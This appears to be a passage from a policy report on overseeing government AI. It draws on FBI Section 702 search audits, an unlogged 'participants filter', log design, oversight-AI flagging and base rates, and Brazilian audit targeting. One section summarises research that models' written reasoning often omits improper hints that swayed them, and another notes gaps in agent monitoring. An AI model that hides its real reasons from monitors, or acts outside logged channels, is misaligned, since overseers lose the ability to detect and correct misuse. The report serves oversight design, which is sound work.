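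Even so, the decline is real and very large. Most of it came after the FBI changed a default setting in 2021 so that a search covered Section 702 data only if the user asked for it. Before then, people had been searching the data without meaning to. An agency that sets up a government AI could similarly leave sensitive databases out of ordinary requests, which would reduce the number of requests that need review.

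The *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), found that sensitive searches rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The totals alone can't show whether the FBI searched for more politicians, journalists and clergy or its staff became better at labelling such searches.

### How many searches broke the rules

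The National Security Division reviewed 9,089 US-person searches from the year after the act took effect and found that 127 broke the rules, a compliance rate of 98.6 per cent. The 9,089 figure doesn't match the table because it includes repeated searches and covers a different twelve months. DOJ OIG relied on these findings and did not examine individual searches itself. An official fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), later gave a rate of 98.9 per cent.

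Of the 127 searches, 68 failed the legal standard for a search. In 37 of those, the user mistyped the search term. In another 13, the user searched too broadly, usually by leaving out a limit the approver had agreed to, such as a restriction to one type of case. Only an audit could have caught most of these errors, because the approver saw a correct request. In the remaining 18, the user did not have enough facts to justify the search. Most of the other violations were failures to get approval, and nearly half of those happened in the first two months of the new rule.

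These figures cover only searches that users had labelled as US-person queries. To check the rest, the division drew a random sample of 498 searches labelled as not about Americans and found that two were about Americans. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 1.4 per cent. Including separate reviews of 18 field offices and one headquarters division, the division found 66 mislabelled searches among about 11,000, or 0.6 per cent. One person, working from outdated guidance, had made 37 of them. In 2021, the division found more than 60,000 labelling errors, over 90 per cent of which were searches about Americans labelled as not about Americans.

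### The reforms that helped

Congress asked DOJ OIG to identify the reforms responsible for any improvement. It said it could not measure each one's effect, because the FBI had introduced so many within a few years, but it credited several. The new default had a "major impact" on accidental searches. Attorney approval appears to have almost eliminated improper batch searches. Reviewers had traced tens of thousands of improper searches to batches between 2019 and 2021, but have found only two that failed the legal standard since September 2023, when the FBI began requiring approval for every batch.

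The inspector general also credited the approval requirements for sensitive searches and for US-person searches in general. Paul Abbate, the Deputy Director until January 2025, said he had refused several sensitive searches because of how they would look or because the FBI could get the information less intrusively. Some requests waited weeks or months. The FBI records only the requests that the Deputy Director approves, so nobody can check whether he refused the right ones. The inspector general recommended recording every request. The FBI objected that this would take resources without protecting anyone's privacy, and the inspector general replied that a spreadsheet would be enough.

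The FBI revised its rule on written reasons several times. At first, users could pick a ready-made reason from a list. In 2021, the surveillance court questioned whether this amounted to a statement of facts, so the FBI made users write their own explanation before they could see the results. Some then found ways to read the results without writing anything, and in September 2023 the FBI began requiring the explanation before the search. Flock's number-plate system instead replaced free text with a list of offences. This makes the records tidier but gives an auditor less to check than a written explanation of the particular case.

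The share of reviewed searches that failed the legal standard fell from about 9.4 per cent in 2021 to 3.1 per cent in 2022, and to less than 1 per cent after the act. The inspector general thinks written reasons contributed, because they make users think about the standard before they search. He also credits training, penalties for careless searches and the ban on most searches intended only to find evidence of a crime. The comparison is rough, because reviewers checked samples in the earlier years and every labelled US-person search after the act. One year of good results was also not enough to show that the improvement would last.

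### Two audits of the same searches

According to PCLOB, an attorney now reviews every US-person search beforehand, and the National Security Division and the FBI's Office of Internal Auditing both audit it afterwards. The second audit adds less than an independent one would, because the division's staff consult the FBI auditors' worksheet before they contact a user, and each office's assessments can influence the other's. DOJ OIG concluded that the two audits may duplicate work unnecessarily.

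The FBI's audit office did not have enough staff to do this easily. During the inspector general's review, its national security unit had three employees, three contractors and more than a dozen vacant posts. The contractors' contract was due to end in 2026. In March 2025, the FBI told the office's staff that the office would become part of another division and lose its own assistant director, who resigned the following month. The inspector general recommended that the National Security Division keep checking every US-person search, and that the FBI's auditors either look at things the division didn't cover or review only a sample.

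An oversight AI could take over some of this routine checking. In 2023, the privacy board recommended that the FBI explore automated review and machine learning to supplement its manual audits. Congress then ordered a study of near-real-time monitoring, and the Director of National Intelligence submitted it in July 2025. The FBI's main search system, which staff described as "ancient" and "brittle", makes it hard to add new technology.

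The FBI's auditors have also developed a tool, the Query Assistant, that rates a proposed search as low, medium or high risk before the user runs it. It explains any problems it finds and can compare the search with past violations. The tool was due to launch in August 2025 as a training aid, and the FBI had not decided how staff would use it. One witness worried that a high score might lead a user to abandon a proper search that could have been fixed by adding a missing fact. An agency could reduce that risk by sending high-scoring requests to an attorney as well as warning the user.

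### Audit fatigue and the searches nobody made

Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses told DOJ OIG they were very worried that staff were no longer making searches they should make, and might miss threats as a result. They blamed paperwork, fear of punishment and "audit fatigue", the burden of answering repeated questions from different auditors. Some users had reportedly decided that "the juice is not worth the squeeze". The effort can seem even less worthwhile because searches often find nothing. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* reports that only 28 per cent of US-person searches returned any information in 2025, down from 38 per cent in 2024.

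Staff call the consequences of an improper search "FISA jail". According to *Section 702 By the Numbers*, anyone involved in a violation immediately loses access to the raw surveillance data until a further review. The inspector general found, however, that the FBI sometimes waives this suspension for mistakes such as typing errors. Serious penalties are rare. The FBI decided more than 800 cases between June 2023 and November 2024 and found negligence in six.

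The evidence of fatigue is mostly hearsay. Witnesses who make searches said they had heard about reluctant colleagues, but none said they were reluctant themselves. Neither the FBI, the National Security Division nor the inspector general has analysed why searches fell. The surveillance court welcomed the decline in 2024 as evidence that the FBI was intruding less on Americans' privacy. At one FBI field office, staff have needed written reasons and an attorney's approval for all their Section 702 searches since June 2023, including those about foreigners. They told the inspector general that they appreciated the "top cover", meaning the protection an approval can give an honest official who later has to answer questions.

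More troublingly, PCLOB reports that the Justice Department has anecdotal evidence of some staff reading the collected messages by hand instead of searching them. That would be slow and could expose them to more private messages than a search would. It would also avoid the approvals and audits, which apply only to searches.

Just Security argues for a warrant requirement instead. A judge would decide before an agent read an American's messages. An agent with a weak case would risk only a refusal, and so would have less reason to be overly cautious. When the FBI was making 200,000 searches a year, the government objected that warrants would overwhelm the courts. That objection is weaker now. Most proposals would let the FBI first check whether the American had been in contact with a target, and ask for a warrant only if so. If 28 per cent of the 7,413 searches recorded in 2025 returned something,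 there would be at most about 2,100 applications, plus any for the unlogged searches. A proposal of this kind failed in the House in 2024 on a tied vote.

No matter who approves the searches, an agency could measure excessive caution directly by taking a random sample of investigations in which nobody searched the data and asking experienced investigators whether someone should have.

### Triggers for a government AI

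Triggers that depend on numbers are the easiest to copy, because software can count the people a request affects without asking the official anything. The FBI at first required approval only for batches of 100 or more searches, but it has since closed that gap. Triggers for serious acts are also easy to copy, because the government AI has to use a particular tool to freeze an account or cancel a passport, and the agency can block that tool until someone approves. Random audits need only a complete log and a selection method that officials can't influence.

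Many of the FBI's other triggers depend on users answering questions truthfully. The software prompts users to state whether a search term identifies an American, whether the search is sensitive, what its purpose is, and who approved it and when. If a user wrongly says that the term doesn't identify an American, the search avoids the approval, the written reason and the guaranteed audit. One employee did this deliberately to see results without writing a justification. In another case, a user correctly described seven searches as media-related on the approval form, but the attorney did not point out that they needed the Deputy Director's approval. The user then ran the searches without that approval and did not mark them as sensitive in the search system.

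The question about purpose is the easiest to evade. The system blocks a search if the user says it is only for evidence of a crime, so a user who wants the results has a reason to give a different answer. Before the ban, the FBI needed a court order to read the results of certain searches of this kind. The surveillance court noted in 2021 that the FBI had never sought such an order, although the Justice Department had reported several violations of the requirement. When the department reported that the FBI had made no such searches about Americans in three months, the court said this "strains credulity".

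A government AI could answer some of these questions, for instance by recognising the name of a candidate or a well-known journalist. The Query Assistant recognises American phone numbers, addresses and passport numbers, and prompts the user to check a label that doesn't match. The approver could also log in and approve the request directly, instead of the system relying on a name and date typed by the person requesting the search. But software can't reliably determine whether an unfamiliar email address belongs to an American, or what an official intends to do with a result.

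For those questions, the official's answer should count only as a claim that someone may check. Random audits should concentrate on requests that skipped review because of the official's answer. Suppose officials tell an agency's system 100,000 times a year that a request doesn't concern a protected person, and 0.6 per cent of those answers are wrong, the share that reviewers found at the FBI. Then 600 requests a year would not get the approval they needed. An auditor who checked a random 500 of the 100,000 would expect to find three of the 600 and have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

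## What the records leave out

An audit measures compliance only among recorded actions. An auditor who draws 500 of 100,000 recorded answers at random has a good chance of finding a common mistake, but even a much larger sample can't include a search that nobody recorded. At the FBI, one tool for viewing Americans' messages left no record for about a decade.

### What a usable log holds

| The log should hold | Without it, an auditor can't tell |
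|---|---|
| The full request, including follow-up questions | What the official asked for |
| The user, and anyone who gave the user the instruction | Who is responsible |
| The authority cited, such as a case number or an approval | Whether the official was entitled to ask |
| Every record the government AI opened | Whose information the official could see |
| The version of the AI model and its standing instructions | Whether a change in the software explains a strange answer |
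| Each action, including searches the AI chose to run | What happened between the request and the answer |
| The result, and who received it | What the official learned and passed on |
| Protection against later changes | Whether someone has edited or deleted any of the above |

PCLOB reports that when the FBI runs a search about an American, Justice Department auditors see the written reason, the search term, the date and the analyst's name. That is a reasonable record of one person typing one search. But a government AI might run forty searches to answer one question, and a log of the question alone would not show any of those searches.

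Software can protect a log by giving each entry a *hash*, a short code computed from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone edits an entry, its hash changes and no longer fits the next entry. An agency that controls the whole log could hide the edit by recomputing every later hash, so it should send the newest hash to an outside body each day. Checking the hashes won't reveal an entry that the software never wrote, because the hashes of the existing entries will still fit together.

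Logs can easily leave out follow-up questions. Suppose a tax official asks an AI for the returns of all 4,000 restaurants in a city, for a legitimate study of cash businesses. He then tells it to show only the one owned by the opposition's treasurer. If the software treats this as a new way to display results it already has, the log may record only the first request. Something very similar happened at the FBI.

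### The participants filter

The FBI's main system for searching Section 702 data has had a "participants filter" since 2014, according to PCLOB. After a first search, an analyst could choose a case file, or a foreign target's phone number or email address, and see a drop-down list of the people who had been in contact with that target and how often each appeared in the results. Selecting someone brought up that person's communications with the target.

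Suppose an analyst properly searches for a foreign businessman and finds 8,000 messages between him and 300 people. One of the 300 is an American journalist. The analyst filters the results by her name and reads the 212 messages that include her. Under the 2024 rules, typing her name into the search box would have required a written reason and the Deputy Director's approval, and the Justice Department would have audited the search, but filtering the results by her name required none of this.

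The FBI did not think of using the filter as a separate search. The filter was also older than the rules on searches. Congress first defined a search of this data in 2018, when it also required agencies to record every search term that identifies an American. The requirements for written reasons and approvals came later. As these rules were added, apparently nobody checked whether the filter was running searches they covered.

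Justice Department lawyers discovered the problem during an office review in August 2024, not in a log. They work for the department's National Security Division, which has no access to the FBI's system, but DOJ OIG explains that they sometimes watch FBI staff use it during office reviews and training. After noticing the filter, they promptly told the surveillance court, then watched the tool in operation and consulted the FBI's technical and legal staff. In February 2025, they concluded that selecting a participant was a new search, with that person's account as the search term. The FBI switched the filter off later that month.

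Just Security calls the months of evaluation inexplicable. The legal question may have needed some time, but the FBI could have disabled the filter, or at least started recording its use, while the lawyers worked on it.

By then it was too late to audit the earlier searches, because the system had not recorded them. The division estimated that if an analyst's first search was proper, "most, but not necessarily all" of the filtered searches that followed would have met the legal standard. But any that concerned Americans had probably broken the rules on approval, written reasons and record-keeping. The division found no information that anyone had used the filter for searches about politicians or journalists, or only to find evidence of a crime, but this is weak reassurance because the investigators had no list of searches to examine.

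The FBI later rebuilt the filter so that each use counts as a search and brings up the usual questions. After the division approved the new version, the FBI turned it back on in 2025.

### The government's case

PCLOB's staff think the risk to privacy was probably minimal. Except in rare cases, the filter showed an analyst only messages that the first search had already returned. *A new report on section 702 of FISA*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, similarly says that narrowing results "was not originally seen as a separate query". On this account, the FBI made an honest mistake about a technical definition, its overseers noticed, and the court heard about it promptly.

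Much of this is persuasive. Nothing published suggests that anyone built the filter to evade the rules, which mostly did not exist in 2014. But the argument about overlapping results would apply equally to searches. PCLOB itself explains that a search never collects new messages and only lets an analyst focus on part of what the government already holds. The filter did the same. The journalist's 212 messages were already among the 8,000, but the analyst might never have read them without filtering by her name.

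This defence also comes from the staff of a board that lacked a quorum. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that the board normally has five members and needs three for a quorum. It had one when the staff published their findings, under a policy for periods without a quorum. The staff's account of how the filter worked agrees with the inspector general's, so the lack of a quorum matters more for the judgement that the risk was minimal.

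### The ruling of 17 March 2026

Just Security also warned that people might be using other search tools outside the rules, on other FBI systems or at other agencies. A secret ruling by the surveillance court suggests that the warning was right. Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) summarises reports in The New York Times and The Washington Post that the FBI had been using another, similar filter without following the 2024 requirements, seemingly with the Justice Department's approval. The National Security Agency and the CIA reportedly had similar tools. If these reports are correct, the published search counts for 2025 are incomplete at all three agencies.

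According to IBTimes UK, the Times reported that the court ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters because narrowing results to one American's messages amounted to searching for that person. The court still renewed its approval of the programme until March 2027, three unnamed people told Bloomberg Law (*Secretive Court Backs Extension of Spy Power as Law Lapse Looms*, 2026).

The public can't check any of this against the ruling itself. The law gave the Director of National Intelligence and the attorney general 180 days, until 13 September, to declassify the ruling or publish a summary of its legal conclusions. In July, Todd Blanche, then the acting attorney general, told senators in writing that he expected to meet the deadline. On 26 October, Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff accused the administration of illegally hiding an opinion that documents "serious abuses". The Times has reported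 that the Justice Department is appealing, but no result is public. The privacy group EPIC sued for the ruling on 24 November. It was still secret four days later, according to *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026).

The available descriptions of the ruling come from anonymous sources and from critics who want a warrant requirement, so the ruling may be milder than they suggest, and the government could settle the question by publishing it.

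### What a 99 per cent compliance rate can hide

FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau's searches were "over 99 percent compliant" according to the surveillance court itself, Homeland Security Newswire reports. According to the court's March 2025 opinion, the Justice Department reviewed searches from 17 field offices, and 99.1 per cent of them met the legal standard. The same opinion describes the participants filter, whose uses nobody had recorded. Both passages can be accurate because the percentage covers only the searches that reviewers could see.

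Counting the missing searches could lower the FBI's compliance rate. The rate of 98.6 per cent for the year after the 2024 act reflects 127 violations in 9,089 recorded searches. Suppose analysts also used the filter 1,000 times that year to read Americans' messages. All 1,000 searches would have broken the rules, because none had the required approval. The rate would then be 88.8 per cent, or 8,962 proper searches out of 10,089. If analysts had used the filter 9,089 times, as often as they ran recorded searches, the rate would be 49 per cent.

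The result is quite different if we ask only whether each search had a good enough reason. Of the recorded searches, 68 failed that test, so 99.3 per cent passed. If 95 per cent of the 1,000 filtered searches would also have passed, the rate drops only to 98.8 per cent. The government stresses that most of the searches were probably justified, while its critics point out that nobody followed the procedures meant to ensure this. Nobody can calculate the true rate on either measure because, according to PCLOB, it is impossible to find out how often analysts used the filter.

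Anyone who publishes a compliance rate should list the tools and systems it covers. The FBI's internal auditors, for example, began checking every search about an American after the act passed in April 2024, but they did not receive logs from the bureau's second search system until March 2025.

An auditor can look for missing entries by comparing two records that different people control. Suppose the tax agency's database counts 52,000 returns released in one month, but the requests in the government AI's log account for only 51,400. Then 600 returns left by some route that the log doesn't cover. The auditor won't know whether anyone misused them, but will know to investigate. Comparing records would not have exposed the FBI's filter if the second record also treated filtering as part of the first search. To find that kind of gap, someone has to sit beside the users and watch what the software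 lets them do, as the Justice Department's attorneys did.

### What the supplier can't see

If an agency's log is incomplete, the company that supplies the AI cannot fill the gaps under the "zero data retention" terms that Forethought describes, because it keeps no copy. There are good reasons for such terms. Keeping a second copy of tax or military data would give thieves another target, and a government would not want a private company reading its plans.

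These terms also prevent the supplier from reviewing past use. Anthropic could search its test transcripts for break-ins by its models because it had kept them, but it could not search a customer's transcripts after deleting them. It would also have no second copy to produce if the customer altered its own log.

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran shows how little a supplier may know about the use of its AI. Forethought notes reports that Claude assisted with targeting. One strike hit a school in the town of Minab. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in that strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used…* (2026). He also said that a human makes the final decision. His statement is not evidence that Claude was involved, but if he can't say whether it was, only the military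 and its other contractors have records that could show it.

A supplier would be a poor overseer even with the data, because it has a commercial interest in keeping the agency as a customer. It would be better to let the supplier delete everything only after the agency's system confirms that a complete entry has reached a log outside the agency's control.

### Secret logs and unofficial tools

Even when a log is complete, classification can make it useless to anyone without permission to read it. PCLOB gave the White House, the agencies and Congress a classified version of its Section 702 study that contains significant information missing from the public version. The 2024 act lets certain members of Congress attend the surveillance court's proceedings, but PCLOB reports that current procedures limit their attendance. Forethought adds that legislatures often lack the capacity to examine government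 AI even where they have access. At least one overseer outside the executive needs the clearance and staff to search all of a secret log.

Officials can also work outside the logged system. The tax official could copy the twelve opponents' returns into a chatbot on his own phone and ask it to find the irregularities. The agency's AI would have no record of the question, so the oversight AI would have nothing to flag. The database might still show that he opened the twelve returns, which is another reason to keep its records separately from the AI's. An agency can make this harder by blocking copying and outside websites, but he could still photograph the screen.

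Even a company that monitors the AI it builds can leave gaps. METR, the evaluation organisation, reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents had not covered all their activity.

### Reasons the AI doesn't write down

Suppose the log does contain everything the government AI wrote, including its reasoning. An auditor might read that the AI selected a restaurant for audit because of unusual cash receipts. The real cause might have been a note in the file that the owner gives money to the opposition.

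*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models' written reasoning mentions such influences. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. Some hints were improper, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent.

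Those models date from early 2025 and were tested on exam questions rather than government work. Newer models may be more candid, but they can also do more without writing anything down, as Anthropic found with Claude Mythos 5.2. Written reasoning probably reveals most when a task is so difficult that the model has to work through it in writing. Many improper requests, such as looking up a rival's tax return or moving one name up a list, take little reasoning.

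An agency should still log the reasoning, because it sometimes reveals an improper influence. But the auditor should treat it as the AI's account of its reasons, much like an official's stated purpose. A better test is to change the suspected cause and run the request again. The auditor could remove the note about the donation, leave the cash receipts as they are, and see whether the AI still selects the restaurant. Because a model's answers vary, the auditor would have to run both versions many times. If the AI selects the restaurant in 90 of 100 runs with the note and 20 of 100 without it, the donation affects the selection, regardless of the written reasoning. The test requires the same version of the model, the same instructions and otherwise the same files, so the log has to identify all three.

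### Compulsory logs and what they cost

Forethought proposes requiring US agencies to keep logs that would count as federal records. Agencies could not legally delete these logs at will, because they may destroy federal records only under schedules approved by the National Archives. Journalists and campaigners could also request the logs under the Freedom of Information Act, although agencies can withhold classified material and much else. A separate law covers the president's own records, so a logging requirement would need to mention requests from the White House explicitly.

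Forethought thinks this is politically feasible in the United States, because Congress has to pass defence and intelligence bills every year and can attach such provisions to them.

A legal duty to keep records would not be enough. The FBI had such a duty but for years didn't record its use of the participants filter, because it didn't count that use as a search. A rule for government AI should not depend on what an agency calls a search or a request. It could require an entry whenever the AI opens, filters or displays information about a person. Engineers could enforce this by making the AI reach every database through one gateway, which releases information only after writing the entry. An agency would need an emergency procedure so that a fault in the log didn't stop urgent work.

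The main drawback of a detailed log of government work is that the log itself would be worth stealing. A tax agency's log would reveal who is under investigation, and a military log could reveal which places the armed forces are studying as targets. A foreign spy who obtained either log would not need to break into the databases behind it. Government leaders could also misuse a log, for instance to find the employee who looked up a document shortly before a newspaper published it.

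Agencies can reduce the damage by recording less content. An entry could state that the official opened tax return 48213 without copying the return, so that a thief would also need access to the tax database. But the agency must then preserve the return as it was on that day, or the auditor may later see a different version. The agency could also encrypt the log so that reading it takes two keys, one held by the agency and one by the outside overseer. An agency under investigation would have a reason to withhold its key, so a court would need the power to release a spare.

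## When there are too many actions for people to check

Even a complete log is of little use if nobody has time to read it. A government AI could take more actions in a day than a team of auditors could read in years, so an oversight AI has to choose the few that people will check. How well this works depends heavily on how rare improper use is.

### A million actions a day

Suppose a tax agency's AI takes 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 20 are improper. Suppose also that the oversight AI catches 90 per cent of the improper actions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the proper ones. Each day it flags 18 improper actions and about 1,000 proper ones. Its *precision*, the share of flagged actions that are improper, is 18 out of about 1,018, or less than 2 per cent.

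If each flag takes a reviewer 15 minutes, the agency needs about 32 full-time reviewers, compared with more than 31,000 to read all million actions. But each reviewer would check 32 flags a day and find a real case only about every other day. Someone who has closed fifty innocent cases in a row may start closing cases out of habit. If the reviewers wrongly cleared a third of the real cases, the agency would catch 12 a day instead of 18.

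The precision is low because of the *base rate*, the share of all actions that are improper:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ share of all actions flagged

If 1,000 of the million actions were improper instead of 20, the same overseer would flag 900 of them along with about 1,000 proper actions, and its precision would be 47 per cent. To reach a precision of 50 per cent with only 20 improper actions, it could wrongly flag no more than about one proper action in 56,000.

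Justice Department lawyers can check every labelled FBI search about an American by hand because there are so few, about 25 a day in the year after the 2024 reforms. Even at that volume, the checks require expertise as well as enough staff. Department witnesses told DOJ OIG that the FBI's own audit office lacked the expertise to take sole responsibility for identifying violations. The tax agency would likewise need 32 people who understand tax investigations well enough to recognise a false reason.

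### Moving the threshold or screening twice

The agency can change how suspicious an action must look before the overseer flags it. It can also have another AI screen the flagged actions before any person sees them. The table shows what might happen, again with invented figures.

| Arrangement | Improper actions sent to people (of 20) | Proper actions sent to people | Precision | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
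| Lower threshold | 19 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 313 |
| Original threshold | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% | 32 |
| Higher threshold | 12 | 100 | 11% | 4 |
| Original threshold, then another AI | 16 | 100 | 14% | 4 |

Lowering the threshold catches one more improper action a day but requires 281 more reviewers. Raising it requires 28 fewer reviewers but misses six more improper actions a day. Precision doesn't count missed actions, so a manager who looked only at precision would think the higher threshold was much better.

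With about the same number of staff, screening twice does better than raising the threshold. The second AI can spend much more time on each action, for example by reading the whole case file and checking it against staff records. That might be too expensive for a million actions but affordable for 1,018. In the table, the second AI passes nine in ten of the improper actions and one in ten of the proper ones to staff.

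Those figures assume that the two AIs make fairly different mistakes, which is less likely if they run on similar models. If the additional AI cleared only half of the 1,000 proper actions, the agency would need about 16 reviewers instead of 4. The additional AI also can't catch the two improper actions that the overseer failed to flag, because it checks only flagged actions.

### Why growth narrows the grounds for review

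Peterson expresses the limit on human review as a simple inequality:

x · q(m) ≤ H

Here *x* is the share of an agency's work that goes through an AI-assisted process. The AI scores each case, and the agency sends a case to people if its score falls in a band that the agency treats as too uncertain for software to settle. The width of that band is *m*, and *q(m)* is the share of AI-assisted cases sent to people, which rises as the band widens. *H* is the share of the agency's total work that people can review.

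Suppose the tax agency has a million cases a day and its staff can review 1,000 of them, so that *H* is 0.001. While the AI handles a tenth of the cases, staff can review 1 per cent of what it does. Once it handles all of them, they can review only 0.1 per cent. The agency might have begun by sending staff every case with a score between 0.4 and 0.8, but now they have time to review only those between 0.7 and 0.8. Software now decides the cases between 0.4 and 0.7, although they are as doubtful as before.

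Peterson concludes that an agency that expands its use of AI has to narrow the band, standardize how it treats recurring cases, or invest in something equivalent. The agency could hire more reviewers instead, but governments often adopt AI to save on staff. The inequality also holds the total amount of work fixed. If AI makes searches so easy that officials request ten times as many, the same staff can review only a tenth of the share they reviewed before, even if the AI's share of the work stays the same.

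Oversight can weaken without anyone openly deciding to weaken it. A technician who sees a growing queue can raise the threshold from 0.7 to 0.75, which shrinks the queue. An agency should therefore record every change to the threshold, along with an estimate of how many improper actions the new setting will miss.

### What a random audit can find

To make that estimate, the agency has to examine actions that the overseer did not select. If auditors draw 3,000 of the day's million actions at random and find nothing improper, they still have only weak evidence about rare misuse.

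If a share *p* of all actions is improper, the chance that a random sample of 3,000 includes none of them is (1 − *p*) to the power of 3,000, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.001. Auditors who find no improper actions in such a sample can therefore say, at 95 per cent confidence, only that no more than about 1 in 1,000 actions is improper, which still allows about 1,000 improper actions a day. A common shortcut for estimating this limit is to divide 3 by the sample size. The limit assumes that auditors recognise every improper action they examine. If they recognise half, it doubles to about 2,000 a day.

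In the example, only 20 actions a day are improper, and the sample has about a 94 per cent chance of missing all of them. To have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, the auditors would have to sample about 150,000 actions, and checking those would take nearly 4,700 reviewers a full day.

Random audits are much better at measuring common errors. If staff enter the wrong case number in 2 per cent of actions, a sample of 3,000 should contain about 60 errors, and the auditors can estimate the rate to within about half a percentage point. The estimate is almost equally accurate whether the agency takes a hundred thousand actions a day or a hundred million, because accuracy depends mainly on sample size.

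Random sampling also gives serious actions the same chance of being checked as trivial ones. A wrong case number and an order to open the opposition leader's tax return each have a 0.3 per cent chance of being among the 3,000. If the order is given only once, the auditors will almost certainly miss it, even though their estimate of the error rate will be accurate.

An agency can improve its chance of catching improper actions by sampling some kinds of action more heavily. Suppose 5,000 of the day's million actions concern politicians, journalists or judges, and 12 of the 20 improper actions are among them. The agency can't review all 5,000, so the auditors draw 1,500 of their 3,000 cases from this group and the rest from everything else. Each of the 12 now has a 30 per cent chance of selection, and the chance of drawing at least one improper action rises to almost 99 per cent. The auditors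 can still estimate the overall rate of improper actions by weighting each case according to its chance of selection. But this approach helps only if the agency correctly guesses where serious misuse is concentrated.

### The cases nobody flagged

Reviewers find far more misuse per hour by checking flagged actions than by auditing at random, but they need random audits to estimate how much misuse the overseer misses.

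In the example, reviewers find 18 improper actions among about 1,018 flags, and the overseer has missed two. Now suppose that 200 actions a day were improper and the overseer caught only 9 per cent of them. The reviewers would again find 18 among about 1,018 flags, but the overseer would have missed 182. The reviewers could not tell from the flagged cases which situation they were in.

Retraining can make this worse. If the agency trains the next version of its overseer only on flags that reviewers have confirmed, the new version will get better at recognising the kinds of misuse the old one caught, but it will have no examples of other kinds.

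Auditors could distinguish the two situations by sampling the unflagged actions. If 182 of them were improper each day, a random sample of about 16,500 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If only two were improper, the chance would be about 3 per cent. Two reviewers could check the sample in about a year, with the actions drawn from across that whole period. This method needs few reviewers to show that an overseer is failing badly, but a year is a long time to wait.

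### Predicting corruption in Brazilian towns

Brazil provides unusually good evidence on using software to choose whom to audit, because for years its government chose by lottery. Starting in 2003, the federal comptroller's office, the Controladoria-Geral da União (CGU), drew 50 to 60 municipalities at a time and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for a couple of weeks to check how it had spent a random selection of federal funds. *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anti-Corruption Policy* (Ash, Galletta and Giommoni, 2021) used the audit results to test whether software could have chosen better.

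The researchers counted a municipality as corrupt if the auditors had found severe irregularities, such as fraud, illegal procurement or inflated invoices. By this measure, 42 per cent of municipalities were corrupt at their first audit. They then gave a program 797 variables from municipal budgets, such as spending on transport and revenue from property taxes. The program built a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers tested it on audit results they had kept out of its training.

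The program classified 72 per cent of the test cases correctly, while always guessing "not corrupt" would have been right 58 per cent of the time. Given one corrupt case and one clean case at random, it ranked the corrupt one as riskier 78 per cent of the time. According to the online appendix of the later published version, by Ash and colleagues, 72 per cent of the cases it labelled corrupt were corrupt, but it found only 56 per cent of all corrupt cases.

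An audit office with few auditors needs only the top of the ranking, where the program did very well. The CGU audited an average of 203 of Brazil's 5,563 municipalities a year. Random audits found corruption in about 47 per cent of them, or 95 municipalities. In a simulation, auditing the 203 municipalities with the highest predicted risk raised this to about 86 per cent, or 174 municipalities. The office could also have found the same number of corrupt municipalities as the random audits did with only 111 audits, 45 per cent fewer. In the version published in 2025, Ash and colleagues also conclude that targeting could detect almost twice as many corrupt municipalities with the same number of audits.

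That estimate may be too high for municipalities that nobody has audited before. In the main test, the program could be trained on one year of a municipality's budget and tested on another, so it may have partly learned to recognise places instead of signs of corruption. When the researchers kept each municipality entirely in either the training data or the test data, accuracy fell to 62.5 per cent, according to the published appendix. The 2021 paper reported that the gain from targeting remained after this change, but a ranking that much weaker would normally produce a smaller gain.

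The researchers also found that targeting would have audited some parties' mayors considerably more often than others'. They then ranked the municipalities separately by the mayor's party and selected the same share from each party for audit. About 84 per cent of the selected municipalities were still corrupt, so in this case political neutrality made targeting only slightly less effective.

The same ranking could protect corrupt officials. In a footnote, Ash and colleagues calculate that an office that audited the lowest-risk municipalities would find corruption in only about 3 per cent of them. A government that did this could announce that 97 per cent of its audits had found no corruption. Outsiders could not interpret that figure without knowing how the government had chosen which municipalities to audit.

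No government carried out the targeting in this study, and officials would probably adapt if one did. Ash and colleagues expect that after the first round, budgets would reveal less about corruption and the program's errors would favour the more cunning mayors. They therefore recommend keeping some random audits, which would give even apparently low-risk mayors a reason to behave and supply new results for retraining the program.

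### Alice and the auditors' workload

Brazil's auditors already use software to screen public purchases. The CGU created a tool called Alice (from the Portuguese for "analyser of tenders, contracts and notices") in 2014. OECD OPSI's *Robot Alice bid contract and notice analyser* notes that the CGU shared Alice with the federal audit court, the Tribunal de Contas da União (TCU), in 2016. Alice reads new tender notices every day and alerts auditors to possible problems, often before the government has signed a contract.

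*ALICE*, by Borges, Belga and colleagues, describes 37 automated tests. Some search tender documents for conditions that might unfairly exclude competitors. Others check suppliers against government databases, including lists of banned companies, or compare prices with past purchases. The CGU has about 1,157 audit staff, and Alice examines about 500 tenders a day.

Auditors can follow up only a small fraction of the purchases that Alice screens. Jornal Panorama Minas reports that Alice screened 118,069 purchases in 2024, including 19,904 by federal bodies that the CGU oversees, and that the CGU opened 206 preventive audits. That is about one audit for every 570 purchases screened, or one for every 97 purchases by the bodies the CGU oversees. The audits covered purchases worth R$25.57 billion, and the completed ones saved R$257 million.

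Many alerts turn out to be wrong. In *Estudo sobre a eficácia e a eficiência do uso da ferramenta Alice*, the CGU auditors Dantas and Martins examined 17 alerts from 2021 about three state-owned technology and telecoms companies. They classified 13 as false positives and four as well founded, a precision of about 24 per cent, although the CGU was still analysing one of the four. The auditors chose the companies partly because the data were easy to get, so the figure may not hold for Alice as a whole. Even if the 17 alerts had been a random sample, they would be consistent with a precision anywhere from about 7 to 50 per cent.

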